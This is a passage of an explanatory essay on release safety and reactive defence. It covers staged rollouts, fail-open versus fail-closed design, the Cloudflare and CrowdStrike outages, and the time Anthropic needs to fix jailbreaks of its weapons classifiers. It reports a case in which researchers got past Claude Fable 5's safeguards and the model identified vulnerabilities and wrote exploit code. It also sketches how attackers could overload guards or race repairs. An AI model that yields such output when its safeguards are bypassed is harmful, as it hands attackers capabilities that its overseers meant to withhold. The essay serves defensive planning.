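Software can monitor a rollout and reverse it automatically. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes Cloudflare's system for releasing programs, which continues, pauses or reverses a release based on measurements from each service. For example, a team might require that server errors make up less than 0.1 percent of a service's responses over ten minutes. Cloudflare also tests these rules on data from past incidents to see how soon they would have been triggered. Uber's software restores the last known good version if error rates, response times or processor use pass set limits.

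Response times and error rates reveal broken software better than they reveal bad decisions. A fraud model that approves every payment responds quickly and produces no software errors. The bank also needs limits on the share of payments blocked and on the distribution of scores, and should compare the old and new models over the same hours. If both get worse, the new model probably isn't the cause. Without that comparison, an attacker might flood the service until response times passed the limit and the software restored the old model, which the attacker already knew how to beat.

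Restoring an old version doesn't always undo what the new one did. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up program that was supposed to find blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. A malformed query returned every customer's blocks instead, and the program began to remove them all. It did so gradually, so an engineer could stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306. Full recovery took another four hours, partly because the program had also deleted settings that engineers had to restore across the network. Similarly, accounts closed and cards blocked by a bad fraud model would stay that way after the bank restored the old model. The bank can find and reverse those actions only if it logged which model version caused each one.

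### Three urgent updates that failed

Security companies release some updates much faster than ordinary software updates because attackers move fast. Three of these releases caused major outages in 2024 and 2025, none of which was an attack.

On 18 November 2025, a file listing the features of Cloudflare's bot detection model, a machine learning model that scores every request, caused an outage. Software rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions that morning. The program that built the file requested a list of columns without specifying a database. After the change, the result included columns from a second database, so the file contained many duplicate features. It normally held about 60 features, and the live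 software had reserved memory for 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

Visitors to many websites got error pages. Some customers still used an older version of Cloudflare's software, which didn't crash but gave every request a score of zero. As a result, sites set to block likely bots also blocked people.

The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went. Engineers were changing the database machines one group at a time, so each new file was good or bad depending on where the software had built it. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) says the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down too, by coincidence. Staff suspected somebody was flooding the network with traffic, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*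 notes that they wasted time gathering details of an attack that didn't exist.

According to Prince's timeline, the first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. The team didn't focus on restoring an old feature file until 13:37, and a good file was in place across the network at 14:30. Diagnosis took more than two hours, and the repair took 53 minutes. A staged release would probably have limited the damage and shortened the diagnosis, because only machines with the new file would have failed.

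Cloudflare deploys every new model in shadow mode first, according to its post *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots*. But it treated the feature file, which the model depends on, as configuration, so the file skipped the release stages.

Cloudflare was still working on repairs when its response to the React flaw caused the outage of 5 December. The React team had given the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to TechInformed (2025). Cloudflare's engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They skipped the gradual rollout only when they turned off the internal testing tool, apparently because the tool didn't affect customers' traffic. The off switch correctly skipped a set of test rules, but later code still tried to read their results and failed because there were none.

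The change reached the whole network within about a minute. According to Cloudflare (2025), it disrupted 28 percent of the applications behind the company's network for about 25 minutes. (Cloudflare earlier described the 28 percent as a share of web traffic.) Automated alerts arrived three minutes after the change, so holding it at 1 percent of servers for even five minutes would probably have exposed the fault.

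The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was harder to reverse. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers to detect intruders. At 04:09 UTC the company released a small file of patterns that describe suspicious behaviour, and Windows computers that received it crashed. The file was not a machine learning model, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Falcon contains such models, but CrowdStrike ships them with full software releases, which go first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers can also choose to stay one or two releases behind. The pattern files skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new threats.

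CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the pattern format had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. The four pattern sets released in March and April accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the July patterns required a specific value there. The program tried to read past the end of its list, and because it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the July file because the tool was also built for 21 values.

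CrowdStrike believed the new file was safe partly because of the four earlier successes, but none of them had used the faulty field. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it. About 99 percent of the Windows installations took ten days to come back online. An automatic rollback can't reach a computer that has crashed, so software of this kind needs a small first release stage. CrowdStrike has since added one, along with a waiting period before each wider release and checks that stop the program from reading past the end of its list.

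### Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare finished its own repairs in April 2026. Cloudflare (2026) describes a new tool called Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it in stages. Software monitors each stage and reverses the change if the measurements get worse. Teams can package anything risky this way, including a feature file or an off switch. Most internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once.

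If the live software can't read a new feature file, it now keeps using the old one. If the old one is unavailable, it lets traffic through without a bot score. Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. New versions go first to the copy for non-paying customers, so a fault should affect only a small percentage of them before the software rolls the new version back.

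Other repairs are meant to speed up recovery. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed. In November, many customers also couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a service that was down. Cloudflare built backup access to 18 important internal services and had more than 200 staff practise using it on 7 April 2026.

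Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. That is believable, because keeping the old file would have been enough in November, and a short first stage would probably have been enough in December. The repairs are less certain to stop a fault that appears slowly, such as a bot model that gradually lets more bots through, because every stage could look healthy.

### Failing stale, open or closed

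When a new model or file doesn't work, the live software must still handle each request. It fails stale if it keeps using the last configuration that worked, fails open if it lets requests through without the check, and fails closed if it blocks them.

Failing stale, or using the old version, is usually the best choice after a bad update, because that version worked until a few minutes earlier. It becomes riskier over time. Cloudflare's *Machine learning models* warns customers that older versions of its bot model may become less accurate as traffic changes. During an attack, the attacker has also learned to beat the old version, so the operator needs an alert when a model has been out of date for too long. If the old version contains a backdoor, the operator shouldn't use it.

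If no working version is available, the choice between failing open and failing closed depends on what each kind of error costs. The payments company described earlier handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and loses $80 on each fraud and $5 on each wrongly blocked sale. If its model is down for an hour, failing open lets through about 42 frauds and costs $3,300, while failing closed blocks about 41,600 honest payments and costs $208,000. Fraud would have to rise more than 60-fold during that hour before failing closed became cheaper. But if the average fraud cost more than about $5,000, as it might for large bank transfers, failing closed would be cheaper even without a rise in fraud.

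Failing open therefore suits bot detection on a shop's public pages, where most visitors are harmless and the shop has other defences. Failing closed suits a login system or a chatbot's guard against weapons questions, where one mistake can do lasting harm. Cloudflare's Access service, which controls who can enter companies' internal applications, failed closed in November. New logins failed, but people already logged in could carry on.

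An attacker can overload a guard that fails open and then send the real attack, or overload one that fails closed to shut out legitimate users. A bank can reduce both dangers by, for example, approving small payments and asking for a one-time code on large ones. After its December outage, Cloudflare planned to let customers choose whether some of its services fail open or closed.

### Staging a release during an attack

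The main objection to staged rollouts is that they leave most traffic exposed to an attack the operator already knows how to stop. Cloudflare once let new firewall rules skip most of the usual stages so that it could respond to newly discovered weaknesses as fast as possible (Willison, 2019). This exemption also let a faulty rule reach the whole network in July 2019.

In the earlier example of the retraining decision, the corrected model prevented $900 of fraud a day, so a 19-hour rollout costs the bank up to about $710 in fraud. If a faulty release to all customers would cost $100,000, and staging would avoid nearly all of that, staging is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault is above 0.7 percent. Containment lowers this threshold to 0.16 percent, because with the one-time code already reducing the attack's success rate to 3 percent, the new model prevents only $200 of fraud a day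 and the rollout costs about $160. The bank should therefore keep the code in place until the new model handles every payment.

The estimate changes if attackers can choose which model they face. If software assigns each request at random and 90 percent go to the new model, a thief who tries the same purchase ten times has a 65 percent chance of reaching the old model at least once (1 − 0.9^10). Assigning each account to one model prevents this, though a thief with many accounts can still search for one on the old model. The last stages of the release therefore provide less protection than the share of requests sent to the new model would indicate, so engineers shouldn't prolong them once the measurements look good.

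Staging also takes less time than the objection implies if the operator has enough traffic. Cloudflare handles millions of requests per second, so 1 percent of its traffic supplies 23,500 requests within about three seconds. At DoorDash, the software that applies fraud rules handles about 10,000 requests per second at its peak, and 1 percent of that supplies the same number in about four minutes. *Fighting Fraud at Scale* (Jiang and Upadhyaya, 2026) reports that DoorDash can write a new fraud rule, test it silently on live traffic and release it safely within minutes. The company cut safe release time by more than 80 percent by separating the rules from the rest of its software, so a new rule no longer has to wait for a new version of the program. DoorDash's figures are for rules, and a new model needs more testing, but they show that an operator can release a change quickly without skipping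 stages.

A smaller operator can write emergency release rules in advance. These should list the checks nobody may skip, such as loading the file in a copy of the live program and running it on a sample of legitimate requests. They can allow the rollout to start at 10 percent of requests instead of 1 percent. For the service with 10 million requests a day, this shortens the first stage from 5.6 hours to 34 minutes but exposes ten times as many people to a fault at any moment. The rules should also set a deadline for completing the postponed tests and name someone on call who can approve the release.

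The operator can also deploy the corrected model first to the traffic under attack. Akamai's automated workflow similarly deploys a better model only to the affected customer's account. The bank could use the new model for small gift-card purchases on Thursday evening and keep all other payments on the old one until the normal stages are complete. This would protect the most exposed traffic early and limit any fault to one kind of purchase. But it would also concentrate false positives on honest gift-card buyers, so the bank should still start with a small share of those purchases, even if that stage lasts only a few minutes.

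## Whether correction after an attack comes soon enough

In the gift-card example, the bank needed 99 hours to protect all its payments, and labelling and training took only 21 of those hours. Whether a correction comes soon enough depends on the whole exposure window and on how much damage an attacker can do during it. Few companies publish response times, but Anthropic has published some for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against questions about weapons.

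### Anthropic's response times

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it could create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one to two hours. Deploying it sometimes added days. The company expected to fix many weaknesses in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. Fixing a more fundamental flaw could take weeks or months, because engineers might have to invent a new kind of defence.

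Anthropic also made a forecast. It expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak, of the sort anyone could find with an internet search, would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That is still 36 to 73 days a year. If such jailbreaks appear one at a time, the share of days on which one works is

share of days = days each jailbreak stays usable / average days between discoveries

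If each fix takes ten days, new jailbreaks must appear at least 50 days apart on average to keep the share to one day in five, and 100 days apart to keep it to one in ten. If each fix takes three days, 15 and 30 days are enough. So the forecast relied on both quick repairs and jailbreaks being hard to find.

Some evidence suggests that successful attacks are hard to find. In a public challenge, 339 people got an early version of Anthropic's classifier system to answer the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average, even though they could see a grading program's rating of each answer, which a real attacker could not. But Anthropic warned that the classifiers it put into production were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat.

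In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, a better result than it had forecast. But it admitted that the jailbreaks it learned of privately, from bounty hunters and other outside testers, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and it did not publish how long the fixes took. The absence of known public universal jailbreaks therefore seems to owe more to the difficulty of finding jailbreaks than to the speed of fixing them.

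One reason for the slow repairs may be that Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. Paying people to attack a new version tests it far better than a two-hour evaluation does, but it takes longer.

### A 78-hour window

Suppose an operator takes 24 hours to detect a jailbreak, 4 hours to confirm it and decide to retrain, and 48 hours to release the correction. These times are assumptions. For building and testing, take 0.6 and 1.5 hours, which fall within the ranges Anthropic reported. The exposure window is

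24 + 4 + 0.6 + 1.5 + 48 = 78.1 hours

| Step | Hours | Share of the window | Window if this step took half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 24 | 30.7% | 66.1 hours |
| Triage | 4 | 5.1% | 76.1 hours |
| Building | 0.6 | 0.8% | 77.8 hours |
| Testing | 1.5 | 1.9% | 77.4 hours |
| Release | 48 | 61.5% | 54.1 hours |

Even if training took no time, the window would shrink by only 36 minutes, so buying faster chips for retraining would be close to a waste of money here.

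This depends on having a small classifier and training data that is quick to generate. Sangfor spends about 14 hours generating data, checking it and training its guard. If building took that long instead of 0.6 hours, it would make up 15 percent of a 91.5-hour window. For an operator that has to retrain its main language model, building could easily be the longest step.

Faster detection helps more than a faster release if the operator has good containment, although the table seems to favour a faster release. Suppose a stricter threshold takes effect as soon as triage ends and stops 80 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Attacks in the remaining 50.1 hours then do as much damage as they would in about 10 hours without containment, so the whole window is equivalent to 38 hours of full exposure. Halving the release time would save 4.8 of those hours, while halving the detection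 time would save 12. An operator with good containment should therefore work on detection first. An operator without it gains more from a faster release, provided the release still includes the stages that catch faulty updates.

Operators can also underestimate how long an attack went undetected, because it is easiest to count from when somebody reports it. Anthropic's one to ten days apparently start when the company learns of a jailbreak. The exposure window starts earlier, when the attack first succeeds, and engineers can often find that moment only by searching old logs for the same technique.

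### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, to defend against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

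The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

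The 19 days between suspension and return don't measure how fast Anthropic can retrain a classifier, because Anthropic did not say when the new one was ready and could not have restored general access before the government lifted the controls. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet some US organisations got it back before Fable 5 returned, after the government approved this on 26 June.

A full suspension is a very effective form of containment because it ends the exposure at once. It also takes the product away from every legitimate user, so it makes sense only if the attack is very dangerous. Anthropic's tests suggest that this attack was not. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that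 researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

The 99 percent figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a modified version would have a better chance of getting through.

The case also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's published draft assigns each cybersecurity jailbreak a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can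 turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find.

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, its level is 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get a 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this standard, the Amazon technique would probably be at or near level 0 if Anthropic's tests were right.

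Under the draft, assessors can also raise the severity level of a jailbreak that has no near-term fix. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. The team should shorten triage, but it won't speed up detection of jailbreaks that nobody reports.

### The case for reactive defence

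Biggio and Roli, like many security researchers, recommend preparing for attacks in advance. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) that, under certain conditions, a defender who waits for attacks can do almost as well.

They represent a system as a map of steps that an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and then moving from it to a database. The attacker picks a route and collects a reward at each place along it. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and spending more on a step makes it more expensive to use. Some steps have a larger attack surface, which means that the same spending protects them less. For each route,

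cost to the attacker = sum over its steps of (defence spending / attack surface)

Barth and colleagues judge a defence by the attacker's total rewards divided by total costs, which they call the return on attack. If the return is low enough, the attacker should give up or go elsewhere.

The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the map and learns about a step only after an attacker has used it. After each attack, the defender moves part of the budget towards the steps it used. Suppose a company has seen four attacks, three through gift cards and one through stolen passwords, and both are equally easy to defend. At this point the method multiplies a step's weight by about 1.53 for each attack that used it. Gift cards get a weight of 1.53³, or about 3.6, and passwords get 1.53, so gift cards receive 70 percent of the budget and passwords 30 percent. A defender who looked only at the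 latest attack would spend the whole budget on one step and leave the other unprotected.

The result compares the reactive defender with one who knows the whole map and all the rewards in advance but must choose one division of the budget and keep to it. For any positive number ε, if the contest lasts long enough, the attacker's return against the reactive defender is at most 1 + ε times the return against the best fixed division. This holds even if the attacker knows the defender's strategy and behaves irrationally. The result assumes that the defender can survive every attack, can move the budget without penalty, and can see which route each attack took.

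Reaction can even be better than planning. Suppose a company has 20 equally exposed systems and only one contains anything that a thief wants. A planner who doesn't know which system that is must split the budget equally among all 20, so the thief's return is 20 times what it would be if the whole budget protected the right one. A reactive defender learns which system matters by watching where the thief goes. Similarly, a software company might discover five equally severe flaws in its product, while attackers exploit only one of them.

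How long is long enough? According to Barth and colleagues' formula, the number of rounds T must be at least

T = [9.19 × (1 + 1/ε) × W]² × ln E

where E is the number of steps on the map, W is the total attack surface of the steps from which an attack can start, and ln is the natural logarithm. Take E = 100 and W = 1. To guarantee that the attacker's return is no more than double what it would be under the best plan (ε = 1), the defender needs about 1,560 rounds. To get within 10 percent, the defender needs about 47,000.

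A round ends only when the defender has responded. A bank that adjusts its defences daily would need more than four years to reach the weaker guarantee, and one that only retrains weekly would need 30 years. These figures assume the worst possible attacker, and a real defender would probably learn much sooner. They are still a reason to use quick measures such as hand-written rules, which let a bank respond many times while it prepares one new model. The figures also show how much the theorem depends on the defender moving its budget freely. Analysts can switch to a new problem in an afternoon, but a corrected model may need days of testing and staged release.

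Barth and colleagues advise companies to monitor attacks, develop the ability to release fixes quickly, and consider all past attacks but give older ones less weight. The last recommendation also applies to retraining guard classifiers.

### When a correction comes too late

Barth and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't apply to a disaster, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned. The bank in the earlier retraining example lost $1,000 a day to fraud, so a 78-hour window would cost it about $3,250, a loss it can absorb and learn from. But if a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the user still has the explanation after engineers correct the classifier.

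Faster correction lowers the risk of disaster but doesn't remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that each exposure window carries a 1 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe and there are ten windows a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. Halving the length of every window, and with it the risk per window, would lower this to about 4.9 percent, which is still far too high.

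Anthropic argues that it can rely partly on quick correction because making such a weapon takes a long time. It expects that people without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for three days would end before they had enough. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how people would use the model. Someone who could get a complete plan in one afternoon would only have to wait for a day with a public jailbreak, and Anthropic's forecast allowed for 36 to 73 of those a year. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough.

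An attack that nobody notices has no upper limit on its exposure window. A skilled attacker could find a universal jailbreak and keep it secret. Anthropic considers this unlikely to succeed because bounty hunters are looking for the same weaknesses. In February 2026, Anthropic added that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also stop undiscovered ones. This is plausible and agrees with the finding that a fine-tuned guard also stops many altered attacks. But the company also disclosed that it was putting less emphasis on offline monitoring, which is one of the few ways to find a jailbreak that nobody reports.

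Sometimes a classifier fails to stop an attack because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Faster retraining would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with the classifiers themselves. To catch this kind of problem, Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to its own platform and to the Amazon and Google clouds to see whether all three blocked the same content. It described this check in February 2026, while its contractors' traffic was still unfiltered by those classifiers.

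In 2025, Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers went down and harmful questions got answered, it would consider that period somewhat worse than one with a public universal jailbreak. Contractors are presumably less likely than the general public to want a weapon, so the danger was probably smaller than the number of conversations suggests.

Attackers may also find new attacks faster than the operator can release corrections. The earlier formula for the share of time a system is exposed, δR / (δP + δR), assumed that the attacker starts looking for a new attack only after the defender has fixed the last one. An attacker who starts as soon as the current attack works, and whose next attack also beats the corrected model, does better:

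share of time exposed = δR / δP, if δP is longer than δR

An attacker can start searching for a new attack while the operator is still repairing the system against the last one. If the repair takes 78 hours and the search takes ten days, the system is exposed 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the attacker waits for the repair before searching again. If the search takes three days, the system is always exposed, because the attacker finds a new attack before the repair is finished. The four people who completed Anthropic's challenge needed 50 hours of effort on average. That is about six days for one person working eight hours a day, but a group that shared the work, or software that searched day and night, might finish within 78 hours. In that case, the operator can gain more by making the search harder than by saving a few hours on each repair.

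Reactive defence is therefore a good main strategy for some systems and a poor one for others. The judgements below are rough.

| System | Loss from one successful attack | Does the operator find out? | Is reaction enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small card payments | Usually tens of dollars | Usually, but disputes can take two months | Mostly, if analysts can add rules before the disputes arrive |
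| Bot detection on a shop's public pages | Very small | Often, from traffic patterns and complaints | Yes, for most shops |
| Malware detection on office computers | Anything from nothing to a company-wide shutdown | Often weeks late | No; the company also needs backups and limits on what programs can do |
| AI agent that handles email and purchases | Depends on what it can do without asking | Sometimes, if the user notices | Only for actions the user can undo |
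| Chatbot guard against weapons questions | Possibly many deaths | Not if the attacker keeps the jailbreak secret | No |

A single company may need both approaches. A bank can respond to gift-card fraud after it happens and still require a phone call before it sends a million dollars abroad.

### Holding back new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.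 Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

The release pause is separate from the six-week delay in CyberScoop's headline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the delay applies to early training of Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January. The training delay has a planned length, though CyberScoop notes that Amodei may extend it, whereas the release pause lasts until the classifiers improve.

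The main advantage of the pause over even a very fast repair is that a model the public can't use has no exposure window. This matters more as models become more capable, because a single successful jailbreak can then do more harm. However, legitimate users have to wait for better models and Anthropic loses sales, which Amodei called costly. The pause also doesn't address jailbreaks of models that are already public, so Anthropic still has to find and correct those.

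Anthropic also can't learn from real attacks on a model it hasn't released. Barth and colleagues' defender learns what attackers want by watching them. A company that holds back a model until its classifiers improve has to learn this in other ways, such as studying attacks on its older models, hiring testers and paying bounty hunters to attack the new one. In February 2026, Anthropic was already paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were trying to find one.
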